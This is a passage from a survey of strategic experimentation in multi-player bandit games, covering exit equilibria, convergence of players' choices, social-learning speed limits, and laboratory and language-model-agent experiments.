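None of these equilibria makes both players strictly better off than playing alone. The player who could be the first to leave has learned nothing from the other by the earliest moment they might leave, because the other would have stayed until then in any case. Leaving at that moment must be one of this player's best plans, and a plan that uses no information from the other player earns at most the solo payoff.

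### When the players also see each other's successes

When outcomes are public, a success by either player keeps both on the risky arm for good. While neither has succeeded, both become pessimistic twice as fast as a lone player would. Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille show that, without a success, the players leave at the same time, but that a range of leaving times is possible in equilibrium.

In the example, the players give up at time 0.69 in the earliest equilibrium, when their shared belief reaches the solo cutoff of 1/7. In the latest equilibrium, they give up at time 1.30, when the belief reaches the joint cutoff p_2 = 1/12. This equilibrium therefore gives them as much as a planner could.

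When players could switch freely, a player near the joint cutoff preferred to hold back and use the other's results. Here, a player who holds back can no longer use those results. While B stays, A compares the cost of its own experiment with the information from both, as a planner would for each player. But once B leaves, A can learn only from its own results, so it leaves too. The players may therefore stop too early because each expects the other to stop.

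The table gives the payoffs and the time at which the players leave if the arm is bad.

| Starting belief 0.25 | Leaving time if the arm is bad | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 1.39 | 1.044 | 1.044 |
| Hidden outcomes, A decides first | 1.39 | 1.044 | 1.099 |
| Hidden outcomes, symmetric | 2.08 on average | 1.044 | 1.044 |
| Public outcomes, earliest exit | 0.69 | 1.083 | 1.083 |
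| Public outcomes, latest exit | 1.30 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

When outcomes are public, both players strictly gain in every equilibrium, even though here they spend less time on a bad arm than they would alone. When outcomes are hidden, they spend at least as much time on it, and at most one of them gains.

A recalculation of a three-round example in Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille's working paper contradicts their claim that players can do better in it when outcomes are hidden. The example has no discounting, each try earns 1 or −1, and the starting belief that the arm is good is 0.9. A good arm earns 1 with probability 0.787, and a bad one with probability 0.213. The recalculation gives each player 1.407 with public outcomes and 1.390, the solo payoff, with hidden ones. Changing the numbers in the example can't make the claim true, because a choice in the second round reveals at most the result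 of the first, and a player who sees that result directly can copy any plan based on the choice.

### Waves of exit in a crowd

Murto and Välimäki (2011), in *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*, study a game with many players and hidden outcomes. Successes are again conclusive. The game has only one symmetric PBE.

In that equilibrium, no player gains from the others' presence, however many there are. Murto and Välimäki (2010) explain why in an earlier version. While nobody is willing to leave, nobody reveals anything, so each player is in effect alone. Once unsuccessful players leave with positive probability, leaving must be one of their best choices, so staying is worth no more to them than the safe arm.

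However, a crowd behaves very differently from a lone player. Each player learns privately and continuously, but the others find out only when somebody leaves. Suppose a very large crowd uses the arm from the example and starts with a belief of 0.25 that it is good. By time 1.39, half the players have had a success if the arm is good, and none have if it is bad. Every player without a success then has a belief of 1/7.

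Now one player leaves. Any given player is twice as likely to leave if the arm is bad, because twice as many players are then unsuccessful. This exit halves the odds that the arm is good, and the other unsuccessful players' belief falls to 1/13. A lone player with that belief would leave immediately. But if all the unsuccessful players left together, their number would reveal whether the arm is good, so each would prefer to wait a moment and find out.

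So each of them leaves with a small probability. If nobody leaves in the next moment, this good news must double the odds that the arm is good, bringing the belief back to exactly 1/7. This requires an average of 2 × ln 2, or 1.39, further exits if the arm is bad, and half that, 0.69, if it is good. The table shows what may happen next.

| Further exits | Probability if bad | Probability if good | Belief afterwards |
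|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.143 |
| One | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.077 |
| Two | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.040 |
| Three or more | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.020 or less |

If nobody leaves, the wave ends. If one player leaves, the others face the same situation again. If two leave, the average number of exits in the next step doubles, and so on. When players can react quickly, the whole wave takes almost no time.

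Each exit in the wave directly causes an average of 1.39 more exits if the arm is bad and 0.69 if it is good. With a good arm, the wave always dies out, after an average of 3.3 exits including the first. With a bad arm, it has an even chance of dying out. Otherwise it grows until everybody has left, which Murto and Välimäki call a collapse. After the first exit, players expect a collapse with probability 12/13 × 1/2 = 6/13. If it doesn't come, by Bayes' rule their belief that the arm is good rises from 1/13 back to 1/7.

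Between waves, seeing no one exit reassures each player just enough to offset their own failures. If the arm is bad, the collapse occurs at rate 0.5, the same rate at which a good arm produces successes. Players therefore stay on a bad arm an average of 2 units of time longer than they would alone.

That delay offsets the whole benefit of the crowd's information. At time 1.39, an unsuccessful player has a 1/7 chance of gaining 1 per unit of time for ever by staying. There is a 6/7 chance that the arm is bad, in which case staying until the collapse is equivalent to losing 1/6 per unit of time for ever. The expected gain and loss cancel exactly, so the player's payoff is again 1.044.

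In the limit of a very large crowd, almost nobody gives up a good arm, whereas half of all lone players would. Everybody eventually leaves a bad arm, but too late. If the players could pool their results, they would learn the truth almost immediately and each could expect a payoff of 1.25. Murto and Välimäki's earlier paper, *Learning in a Model of Exit*, similarly finds that nearly all players make the right choice in the long run, but their payoffs are well below what they could get by sharing information.

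### When some players have worse luck than others

The lack of gain depends on all unsuccessful players being alike, so that they become indifferent between staying and leaving at the same time. Murto and Välimäki consider players with different private costs of staying. Those with the highest costs leave first and get only their solo payoffs, while those with lower costs gain by learning from these exits. Similarly, if a bad arm also produces some successes, players with different numbers of successes hold different beliefs. Only the most pessimistic are then close to leaving, and every player can expect more than the solo payoff before play starts.

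Differences of this kind are central to the model in Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007), the published version of the paper with the fishing crews. Players choose in rounds, and results vary continuously. None is conclusive, but a single result can be very good or very bad news.

A player's private belief uses only the player's own results. To get the full belief, one multiplies the private odds that the arm is good by

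When a player sees that the other player hasn't given up, she multiplies her odds that the arm is good by P(the other player would still be here if the arm is good) / P(the other player would still be here if the arm is bad).

This ratio is never below 1, but its size depends on the other player's strategy. B's presence would be almost uninformative if B planned to leave only at a private belief below 0.001, but very good news if B planned to leave at any belief below 0.99.

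Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille prove that in every Nash equilibrium, each player leaves when their private belief falls below a cutoff. The cutoff depends only on the round and on who has left and when. Players never randomise.

- While B stays, A's cutoff is always below the solo cutoff, and it never rises. A needs worse results of its own to give up, both because B's presence is good news and because A may still learn from a later exit.
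- If both players use the same strategy and both stay, their cutoffs fall towards zero. Even so, they don't keep each other on a bad arm for ever. If the arm is bad, both eventually leave, and if it is good, there is a positive chance that neither ever does.
- Once B leaves, A's cutoff stays constant, because A now faces a lone player's problem. At some dates, B's exit makes A's cutoff higher than the solo cutoff. At others, it can leave A more optimistic than A's own results justify, since B lasted that long before giving up.

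With two players, the cutoff never rises while B stays. B's presence becomes better news over time, which pushes the cutoff down. A may also have less left to learn from B's next decisions, which would push it up, but Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille show that the first effect is stronger. Their proof doesn't extend to more than two players.

These cutoffs imply that every player strictly gains in any equilibrium where all players start on the risky arm. With positive probability, a player's private belief falls between the equilibrium cutoff and the solo cutoff, where a lone player would leave the risky arm but a player who can observe others strictly prefers to stay.

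As the number of players grows, the exits after the first round of results come to reveal whether the arm is good. Suppose a good arm earns 1 more than the safe arm on average and a bad one earns 1 less, with normally distributed results and a standard deviation of 1. Let δ be 0.9 and the starting belief 0.5. In a very large group, a player deciding whether to stay for a second round expects to know by the third whether the arm is good. The player should therefore stay if their private belief is above 0.1/1.1, or 0.091. About 44% of players fall below this if the arm is bad, but only 1.6% do if it is good, so the share who leave shows which kind of arm it is. Only the 1.6% who leave a good arm make a lasting mistake.

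Random waves don't occur here because a single round can make some players pessimistic enough to leave whatever the others do. Murto and Välimäki assume that becoming that pessimistic takes time, so everyone reaches the cutoff before anyone has revealed anything.

The same results apply to firms deciding when to make an irreversible investment, where investing takes the place of leaving. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille show that if a player acts at the same times in both games, the player's expected payoffs from the two always add up to the same constant. In the investment game, a competitor's decision to keep waiting suggests that the project is poor.

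### Players who may return but switch only once

Narayanan (2022), in *Social learning via actions in bandit environments*, allows players to return to the risky arm, but looks for equilibria in which they behave almost as if they couldn't. Players can't see one another's outcomes, and they all choose at the same time. Each player has a fixed date for giving up the risky arm and then stays away for good, unless another player keeps using it past their own date. This proves that the other player has had a success, so everybody then uses the risky arm forever.

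If all players start with the same belief, nobody experiments longer than they would alone. The last player to stop can't influence what anybody does afterwards, so experimenting once their belief is below the solo cutoff would not raise their expected payoff.

Players can still gain, because a player who has given up a good arm can return to it. For example, with the arm and starting belief from the earlier game with hidden outcomes, two players who each make three tries and then reveal their results get 3.548 each, compared with 3.189 for a player playing alone.

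Getting the players to make all three tries is harder. Narayanan's existence proof treats the last try as if the player were alone. But Renault and colleagues show that, when players take turns, a try is worth less to someone who is about to see the other's results. In this example, which meets Narayanan's condition for existence, a player who has failed twice does 0.41 better by skipping the third try and waiting. The plan therefore needs a threat like the earlier one, in which, if A stops early, B becomes convinced that the arm is good. Narayanan uses the weakest version of PBE, which allows that implausible belief.

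The result that nobody experiments longer than alone survives this objection, since free news only makes the last try less attractive.

Players who start with different beliefs may experiment for longer. In one of Narayanan's examples, a player who would stop after three failures if alone makes a fourth try because two players who are more optimistic are watching. Stopping would reveal the three failures and discourage those two, and the player wants to see the results of their further tries. The example uses the same shortcut for the optimists' last tries. The most optimistic player never experiments longer than they would alone, because they are always among the last to stop and have nobody left to encourage.

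## Whether players end up making the same choice

In the large exit game of Rosenberg and colleagues, a few unlucky players permanently abandon a good arm while everyone else stays with it. They would return if the rules allowed it. When players can return, it is less obvious whether two players who watch each other could permanently settle on different arms.

The economist Michael Rothschild raised this question in a 1974 paper that treats a firm's choice of price as a bandit problem. Players who cannot see each other often end up making different choices. With the arm from the alternating game and a starting belief of 0.5, a lone player abandons a good arm with probability 1/8. The chance that exactly one of two isolated players abandons it, so that their choices differ forever, is therefore 2 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 22%.

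### Two arms of unknown quality

*Mutual observability and the convergence of actions in a multi-person two-armed bandit* (Aoyagi, 1998) considers two risky arms and any number of players who see each other's choices but not the outcomes. If the two arms' success probabilities differ by at least some fixed margin, all players eventually settle on the same arm with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium. Aoyagi published a correction in 2011. Brânzei and Peres describe the result as covering the case where each arm has only finitely many possible success rates.

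*Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (2024) calls the result a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that rational people who start from the same prior cannot agree to disagree. A short, similar argument shows why players who watch one another end up making the same choice. It requires only that the two arms are never exactly equal.

Suppose the tile firms choose between two new techniques with unknown success rates x and y, and each firm cares only about its own earnings. A firm may use the technique that looks worse for a while, to learn about it or to get its neighbour to reveal information. But it will not give up more earnings than it expects to gain from what it may still learn. That gain shrinks to zero because the firm's expectations settle as evidence accumulates. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009), in *Informational externalities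 and emergence of consensus*, prove in a general model that all motives for experimentation eventually disappear when players affect each other only through information.

In the long run, each firm settles on a single technique that it expects to be the best, and learns its rate. A firm that kept using both would learn both rates and drop the worse one.

Now suppose A settles on the technique with rate x and B on the one with rate y. A knows x and does not want to switch, so given all its information, it expects y to be at most x. B knows y and expects x to be at most y. Both firms can see who uses which technique, so both inequalities also hold on average across all the cases that lead to these choices. The average of y is therefore at most the average of x and vice versa, so the two averages are equal. This is possible only if A expects y to equal x on average, whatever rate A has found,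 and B likewise expects x to equal y on average.

Both can be true only if x and y are always equal. A's expectation implies that the average of xy equals the average of x², and B's implies that it also equals the average of y². The average of (x − y)², which is the average of x² − 2xy + y², is therefore zero. If the techniques are never equally good, the firms cannot have settled on different ones.

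### One safe arm and one risky arm

Brânzei and Peres prove that players end up agreeing in their model, which has one safe arm, one risky arm and hidden outcomes. In every Nash equilibrium, two neutral players eventually settle on the same arm with probability 1, and so do two rivals. The result holds for any prior that puts zero probability on a success rate of exactly s. If the arms could be equally good, a player might lose nothing by using either, so the two would not have to settle on the same one.

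Neutral players end up making the same choice. If both firms try the new technique only finitely often, both end up with the old method. Otherwise one of them, say A, keeps trying it forever. A must then have learned that the technique is better, since it would have stopped if the technique were worse. B sees A carry on, draws the same conclusion and adopts it too.

The proof of this uses a firm's belief about the technique rather than its record of successes, because the record can be misleading. Brânzei and Peres give an example in which s is 0.7 and the technique's rate lies either between 0 and 1/4 or between 3/4 and 1. A firm with 65 sound batches out of 100 has a record below 0.7, but those results are about 200 trillion times as probable at a rate of 3/4 as at a rate of 1/4, so the firm should keep the technique. The proof shows that records as misleading as this become very rare after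 many tries.

### Why rivals are harder to analyse

A neutral firm can judge a switch by its own future earnings, but a rival must also consider how the other firm will react. A rival that knows the technique is good may hesitate to adopt it, because doing so would alert the other firm. Brânzei and Peres address this problem by using the fact that one rival's gain is always the other's loss, so the two cannot both profit from repeatedly using the inferior arm.

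Suppose the technique is bad and only A keeps using it. A falls further behind on average, and eventually knows it. A could stop the losses by going back to the old method for good, since nobody can average more than s with a bad technique.

If both firms keep using a bad technique, each use leaves A in a worse position relative to B than the old method would. A would accept that only if it expected to take the lead later. But B can go back to the old method and, apart from a vanishingly small risk, avoid falling behind. Because the firms' leads always add up to zero, A's expectation cannot be right.

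If the technique is good and A keeps using it, B eventually infers that it is good. B could then use it forever without falling behind, and would do better this week than with the old method. B would keep returning to the old method only if that could give it a later lead, and A can prevent that by sticking with the technique.

### Partners who never settle

Partners, who want the largest joint total, may never settle on one method. In Brânzei and Peres's example, both firms already know both success rates, so they have nothing to learn. Suppose the old method gives a sound batch 60% of the time and the new technique 80%, with δ at 0.9. B uses the old method every fifth week and the new technique in the other weeks. A always uses the new technique, but if B departs from its pattern, A will switch to the old method permanently.

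Counting from a week when B is due to make a detour, B's detours lower the joint total by 0.49. If B skipped the detour, A would carry out its threat, lowering the total by 1.8. B therefore keeps to its pattern, and A has no reason to deviate either. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which B switches between the arms forever. The same construction works for any δ above 1/2 if the detours are rare enough.

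The equilibrium is not perfect, because A would have no reason to carry out the threat. Once B has used the better arm in the wrong week, A would be giving up 0.2 a week for nothing, and A cares about B's earnings as well as its own.

Brânzei and Peres point out that their example leaves open whether partners must settle in every PBE. They need not, because a milder threat is credible. Suppose that if B departs, both firms use the old method for two weeks and then the new technique for ever, and that the two weeks start again if either firm refuses to take part. This punishment lowers the joint total by 0.68, which is more than the 0.49 B could gain by departing. Counted from the first of the two weeks, taking part means a loss of 0.76, while refusing means a loss of 0.88, made up of 0.2 at once and 0.68 through the restart. So neither firm refuses, and B goes on switching for ever. Partners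 who can agree on a plan beforehand would never choose this one, since both do better by always using the new technique.

Players more hostile than rivals can also fail to settle on the same arm. Suppose each firm's utility is its own total minus twice the other's, and again both know the two success rates. Each firm then prefers both using the worse arm to both using the better arm. In Brânzei and Peres's construction, A always uses the worse arm, and B does too except at regular intervals, say every fourth week. If either firm departs from this pattern, both use the better arm for ever. This threat is credible without any further arrangement, because the better arm is each firm's best choice in any week when its choice does not affect what happens later.

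### More than one risky arm

Brânzei and Peres list as an open question whether players end up agreeing when there are several risky arms, both for neutral players and for rivals. The averaging argument answers this question for neutral players. Because it involves only two players and two arms at a time, it covers any finite number of either, provided every player sees all the others' choices and no two arms can be equally good.

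Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille's 2009 paper also gives tight conditions for players to reach a consensus in a much wider class of games. Their 2024 *Corrigendum to "Informational externalities and emergence of consensus"* corrects the condition for one of the 2009 results.

Whether rivals with several risky arms end up making the same choice is an open question. The proof for one risky arm relies on players being able to fall back on the safe arm, because both know exactly what it earns. A rival with two risky arms may know only what the one it has been using earns, and switching to the other could set off a reaction that makes it worse off. Brânzei and Peres's theorem also does not cover players who put some negative weight on the other player's total, but less than rivals do.

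### Agreeing on the wrong arm

None of these theorems implies that the players settle on the better arm. Players who all stop experimenting make the same choice, whichever arm is better. For example, rivals with a uniform prior, s = 0.65 and δ = 0.9 never try the new technique, although it is better with probability 0.35.

In the alternating game, players can agree on a choice and still be wrong. When outcomes are public, two players give up after three failures between them. When outcomes are hidden, there is an equilibrium in which each player tries the arm three times and then reveals the results, so they give up only after six failures between them. The table shows what they end up choosing if the arm is good.

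| If the arm is good | Both keep it | Only one keeps it | Both abandon it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can see the other | 76.6% | 21.9% | 1.6% |
| Public outcomes | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Hidden outcomes, three tries each | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% |

When outcomes are public, the players always end up making the same choice, but seeing each other's results only leads them to make the same mistake. When outcomes are hidden, they make more tries, and each player's chance of abandoning a good arm is 1/64, down from 1/8 with public outcomes.

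An outsider who sees a whole industry using the same method can't conclude that it is the best, because the firms may all be relying on the same few trials.

### How long it takes

A theorem about what eventually happens gives no limit on how long it takes. The inequality that Brânzei and Peres use guarantees, with 99% confidence, that a firm's observed success rate is within 0.1 of the true rate after 265 tries. The same guarantee for 0.01 requires about 26,500. If the new technique is only slightly better or worse than the old one, the firms may take a very long time to find out which. When δ is 0.9, the weeks after the fiftieth together carry about 0.5% of the total weight, so agreement that late adds almost nothing to a player's payoff.

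Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, shows that more observers can do little to speed up learning in a related setting. In every period, each member of a network receives a private signal about an unknown state of the world, sees what its neighbours chose in the previous period, and then chooses an action. Each state has exactly one correct action. Brandl measures the speed of learning by the rate r at which the probability of a wrong choice falls, so that this probability is roughly e^(−rt) after t periods.

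Suppose there are two states and each signal points to the true one with probability 0.6. If a member acts alone, the probability of a mistake falls by about 2% every period, so it halves about every 34 periods. If 100 members could pool their independent signals, it would fall by about 87% every period.

When members see only actions, nearly all of this extra information is lost in a large network. Brandl proves that the slowest learner's rate can't exceed a limit that depends on how informative each member's own signals are. The limit doesn't depend on the number of members, the shape of the network or the strategies they use, so it would hold even if a planner dictated everybody's behaviour.

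The reason is that choosing correctly conflicts with informing others. To make mistakes very rarely when some action is correct, a member has to go along with neighbours who all choose it, even if the member's own signals favour another action. But if every member is that reluctant to differ from its neighbours, they may all get stuck on the same action when it is wrong. To prevent this, members must sometimes follow their own signals instead, and then they will sometimes be wrong when their neighbours are right.

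Observation still helps up to the limit. Brandl describes a plan for a network in which everyone sees everyone, where members follow their own past signals if these point strongly to one state and otherwise copy the most common action of the previous period. If signals are independent and the group is large enough, this plan brings every member's rate as close to the limit as the planner likes.

The limit on how fast the slowest member learns also applies to everyone when members are rational and discount future payoffs, as long as information can flow from each member to every other. Huang, Strack and Tamuz showed in 2024 that all members then learn at the same rate in equilibrium, because a slow learner could imitate a faster neighbour. In a sparse network, the limit remains even if members see their neighbours' signals as well as their actions. If signals are independent across members,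 this limit depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood, however large the whole network is.

Members in Brandl's model receive signals whatever they choose, so unlike players in an experimentation game, they do not have to give up a payoff to learn and cannot free-ride on one another's experiments. If they learn at a positive rate, however slow, they eventually become almost certain to choose correctly. In a bandit problem, players learn about the risky arm only when someone uses it, so if they all return to the safe arm, they stop learning and may stay wrong forever. Brandl's limit therefore does not carry over directly to bandit problems.

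## What people and language models do in these games

Equilibrium theory assumes that players update their beliefs exactly and correctly predict one another's plans. There have been few experiments on how people play when they can learn from one another's trials, and in most of them every player sees all the results.

### A laboratory test with public outcomes

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had 100 volunteers at a university in Sydney play the exponential bandit, in which a single success proves the risky arm good. The volunteers played in 20 pairs and 20 groups of three.

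The safe arm paid 10 points a second. The risky arm was equally likely to be good or bad. A good one paid 2,500 points at random moments, on average once every 100 seconds of use, and a bad one never paid. Players could switch arms at any time, and they saw everyone's choices and payoffs. Each game ended at a random time, after 120 seconds on average, which has the same effect as discounting. Each group played six games, and each person took home the earnings from one of them, at one Australian dollar per 100 points.

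In half of the groups, the risky arm had the same quality for all members. In the other half, each member's arm was good or bad independently, so players learned nothing about their own arm by watching the others. The independent groups served as the solo comparison. Hoelzemann and Klein drew the random events for the six games in advance and used the same draws for both kinds of group.

With these numbers the solo cutoff p_1 is 0.233. (A planner would continue to 0.164 with two players and 0.127 with three. The paper's table of cutoffs gives 0.103 and 0.054, which don't fit its own formula, but its payoff predictions use the right values.)

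In the best PBE, everyone uses the risky arm until the belief falls to p_1 and then stops, as a lone player would. In Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, people could use only one arm at a time, which rules out the symmetric MPE, where players divide their effort between the arms. In the other simple MPE, at least one player avoids the risky arm at beliefs between p_1 and about 0.34 in pairs, or 0.36 in threes, and the players swap roles at least once. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore measured free-riding by how much less people used the risky arm in this range when the arm was shared.

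| | Pairs, shared arm | Pairs, separate arms | Threes, shared arm | Threes, separate arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the risky arm, all beliefs | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| Time on the risky arm, free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time on the risky arm, more optimistic beliefs | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Plays that followed a cutoff rule | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one person on the risky arm | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
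| Switches per person per game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The top row alone doesn't show whether people free-ride. When two people share an arm, they see each other's failures and their belief falls faster, so they should stop sooner even if neither free-rides. Given the draws, the best PBE predicts 61% for pairs and the MPE predict 60%.

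The free-riding range is more informative because the people compared there have similar beliefs. In this range, the best PBE predicts that people in both kinds of group will spend 100% of their time on their arm. People with a shared arm spent 27 percentage points less time on it than people with separate arms spent on theirs, which counts against the best PBE and looks like free-riding.

But most of that gap was already there at more optimistic beliefs, where a player does best to experiment whatever the others do. In pairs the gap was 22 points at those beliefs and 27 in the free-riding range, an increase that Hoelzemann and Klein found statistically significant (p = 0.039). They found no such effect in groups of three. So people did hold back when others could supply the information, but the beliefs at which they did so only loosely matched the theory's predictions.

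### Taking turns

The evidence of turn-taking is stronger. A play fits a cutoff rule if the person starts on the risky arm and leaves it at most once before a success or the end of the game. About four in five plays fitted when the arms were separate, so people had no general difficulty with such rules. When pairs shared an arm, 35 plays fitted, but 30 of them came from two games that left little time to do anything else. One lasted 32 seconds, and in the other a player had a success after 9 seconds. In the remaining four games, only 5 of 80 plays fitted.

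In pairs with a shared risky arm, exactly one person was on it 63% of the time before the first success. If two people switched at random, each with the same chance of being on the arm at any moment, exactly one would be on it at most half of the time. Many pairs must therefore have been coordinating in some way.

Hoelzemann and Klein reject the best PBE on these grounds and consider the behaviour closer to the simple MPE, in which players alternate between experimenting and watching. The case is weaker for groups of three, which had a lone experimenter less often than pairs did. They don't regard the behaviour as proof that people were playing an MPE, and suspect that people simply found taking turns attractive.

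People also had little to gain from looking for the best PBE. In pairs, it paid only 8 to 11 points more per game than an MPE, or about ten Australian cents. The experiment shows that people don't adopt the best equilibrium just because it is simple, but it doesn't show whether they would if it paid noticeably more.

### Who gained, and by how much

With a shared arm, pairs earned on average 205 points more per person than people with separate arms (p = 0.067), and groups of three earned 439 more (p = 0.010). Eye-tracking supports the explanation that they were learning from one another. In pairs with a shared arm, 39% of players' looks at payoff displays were at their partner's, compared with 14% in pairs with separate arms.

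The size of these gains is much less reliable than their direction. In theory, one partner should add 67 to 78 points to a player's payoff, and two partners should add 93 to 114. With only six sets of draws, the timing of a few lucky successes can easily multiply such figures. Hoelzemann and Klein caution against using the payoffs for anything beyond comparing treatments. The averages also don't show whether everyone in a group gained, or only those who watched more than they experimented.

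After a success, people behaved almost exactly as predicted. The groups had 175 successes in all, and only six people failed to stay on the risky arm until the end of the game.

### Do groups produce more information than one person?

In the exponential bandit, players should stop at p_1 however many of them there are, but people continued below it. In the longest game, members of pairs with a shared arm spent 51% of their time on it at beliefs below p_1, compared with 66% for people in pairs with separate arms. Hoelzemann and Klein conclude that there was no encouragement effect, because each person experimented less with a partner than alone. That agrees with the theory for conclusive successes. But two people at 51% each have a combined rate of experimentation about one and a half times that of one person at 66%, so the pairs produced more information at these beliefs than a person alone.

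Kwon (2020) found the same thing in an experiment designed to measure it. According to the abstract for the University of Melbourne's *Experimental Economics Seminar*, the experiment used an adapted exponential bandit in which players can work out the correct belief with almost no calculation. The median person playing alone produced almost exactly as much information as theory predicts, while people in groups tended to produce more than they would alone. Errors in applying Bayes' rule are therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

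Kwon also found that people responded to the current belief and not to what the others had done earlier, which is the defining property of an MPE. Rewards and punishments, which sustain the best PBE, therefore can't account for the extra experimentation.

Lone players often do worse when they have to work out the beliefs themselves. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, report that people choosing between a safe arm and a risky one tend to give up on the risky one too early. Hudja and Woods suggest mistaken beliefs about experimentation as a possible cause, which would fit Kwon's result.

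### When it is clear who should go first

In the one-try game, the rules did not determine which firm would try first. *Be My Guinea Pig* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2009) removed this uncertainty by giving the two players different safe payoffs. Fifty-two people played 20 rounds of a two-period game in changing pairs. In each period, the safe option paid $4, $8 or $12, depending on the player. The risky option was three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls, and each red ball drawn paid $5. Both players saw any first-period draws before choosing again.

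If every share of red balls is equally likely, the draws are worth $7.50 on average. A player with $4 should always draw, and a player with $12 should never draw in the first period. The interesting player is the one with $8:

- With a $12 partner, nobody else will draw. Drawing is worth $16.75 over the two periods and staying safe is worth $16.
- With a $4 partner, the partner will draw anyway. Watching is worth $17.25 and drawing as well is worth $16.89.

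The $8 players drew in 47% of cases with a $12 partner and in 22% with a $4 partner. They free-rode, as predicted, but they also failed to draw more than half the time when their partner would not. This suggests they gave too little weight to what they could learn, since a player who looks only one period ahead would prefer the safe $8 to $7.50. The correct choice was worth only 75 or 36 cents to them. Players with $4 or $12 stood to lose more than $3.50 by choosing wrongly, and they chose wrongly in only 5% and 2% of cases, respectively.

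When only one member of a pair drew, it was the predicted one at least 96% of the time, so unequal payoffs can settle who goes first. In equilibrium, though, only the $8 player benefits from the pairing, gaining 50 cents from having a $4 partner, while the $4 player gets exactly the solo payoff.

The published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), also reports too little experimentation and a clear strategic effect. Hoelzemann and Klein object that the players did not know how likely each composition of the urn was. Some may have avoided the draws because they disliked unknown odds rather than because they undervalued information.

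### Seeing or not seeing a partner's effort

Bonatti and Hörner predicted that partners who share the reward from a success work harder when they can't see each other's effort. Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, tested this online with 384 students in Amsterdam, who played 30 rounds in changing pairs.

Each project was equally likely to be good or bad. In each of two stages, each partner chose an effort between 0% and 100%, at a private cost that rose to €2. A good project succeeded with probability equal to the partners' average effort, and a success paid each of them €13. In half of the joint-project sessions, partners saw each other's first-stage effort before choosing again.

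| Joint project | Hidden effort | Visible effort |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| First stage, observed | 61% | 71% |
| Second stage, equilibrium | 65% | 77% |
| Second stage, observed | 34% | 27% |

In equilibrium, visible effort is low at first because a partner who sees hard work fail becomes pessimistic and works less later. The students instead worked harder when their partner could see them. The difference is borderline significant over all rounds (p = 0.058) and slightly clearer in the second half (p = 0.046), so inexperience doesn't explain it.

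The students did understand the effect that should have discouraged them. When a partner's visible effort was 10 points higher, a student's own belief in the project was 1.6 points lower on average, and students with lower beliefs worked less in the second stage. They also expected their partners to respond in this way. Brütt's preferred explanation is that people set an example with their early effort and so create a norm of working hard. Effort was also higher when visible (57% against 50%) in sessions where partners had separate projects and could learn nothing about their own from each other, which points to a social motive more than an informational one.

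Brütt concludes that teams largely overcome free-riding. They do so in early effort, but that doesn't necessarily make them better off. Putting the students' average efforts into the game's payoff formula gives €4.02 per person, after costs, when effort is visible and €3.92 when it is hidden. The equilibrium payoffs would be €4.01 and €4.07, and the best plan would give €4.50. The extra early effort brought little because the students cut back so much in the second stage. Accounting for differences between people would lower the first two figures, because the cost of effort rises steeply.

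### Hiding results

Brütt varied what people saw of each other's choices but made every success public. Evidence on hidden outcomes comes from other settings, such as innovation contests, in which people compete to make a discovery. Hudja and Woods describe an experiment by Deck and Kimbrough (2017) in which these contests performed better when contestants did not hear of their rivals' successes. This agrees with the theory that an organiser can gain by hiding successes, but contestants compete for a reward, whereas neutral players lose nothing when somebody else succeeds.

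*When to stop social learning from a predecessor in an information-foraging task* compares people who watched a demonstrator's choices, rewards or both before continuing alone. Those who had seen only choices stopped relying on the demonstrator at about the same time as those who had seen both, but explored more afterwards. Hiding rewards led to more experimentation, as in Renault and colleagues' comparison of hidden and public outcomes. The reason must be different, because the demonstrator learned nothing from the watcher and so nobody could gain by free-riding or bluffing.

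### Evidence from oil leases

Outside the laboratory, neighbours may act alike because the same shock hits both, even if neither learns from the other. Hoelzemann and Klein avoid this problem by assigning shared and separate arms at random. Field researchers have to find a pattern that a common shock would not produce.

In Hendricks and Porter's drilling records, that pattern is the peak in drilling just before each lease's five-year deadline. The government sold the leases over 25 years, so a shock in any one year would have hit leases of different ages and could not easily have caused a common peak in the final quarter.

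The deadline could still cause some of the rush, for example if firms put off all costly decisions. The records support the prediction that firms delay to learn from one another. But they don't show what each owner would have earned without neighbours, so they can't show whether the firms ended up better off.

### Language-model agents

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, play a bandit for 20 rounds. The safe arm paid 10, and the unknown arm paid 24 minus a fee of 8. Ilami and Heydari varied the number of links in the observation network, where each link showed one agent another's past choices but never its rewards. The group's discounted total rose from 1,823 with no links to 2,031 when every agent observed all the others. Always choosing the safe arm would have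 given about 1,283, and always choosing the unknown arm about 2,053, so the agents achieved 70% of the possible improvement without links and 97% with all of them. Rearranging a fixed number of links changed the total by less than 2%. These results are limited evidence about free-riding, because the unknown arm always paid more than the safe arm, even on the first try, and one try revealed its value. The prompt gave no odds, so there is no equilibrium or solo payoff to compare the results with. According to the description of the game, agents without links also heard the best reward found so far, so information didn't spread only through links. Ilami and Heydari used only one model and report group totals, which don't show whether each agent gained.

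### Predictions that still need a test

None of these experiments has neutral players who can learn from each other but cannot see each other's outcomes. The main predictions for that case are therefore untested, including that players sometimes continue after a failure so that others will think they have succeeded. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest such a test, which would only require removing the other players' payoffs from the screen in their set-up. They also suggest testing the encouragement effect when successes are inconclusive or news is gradual.

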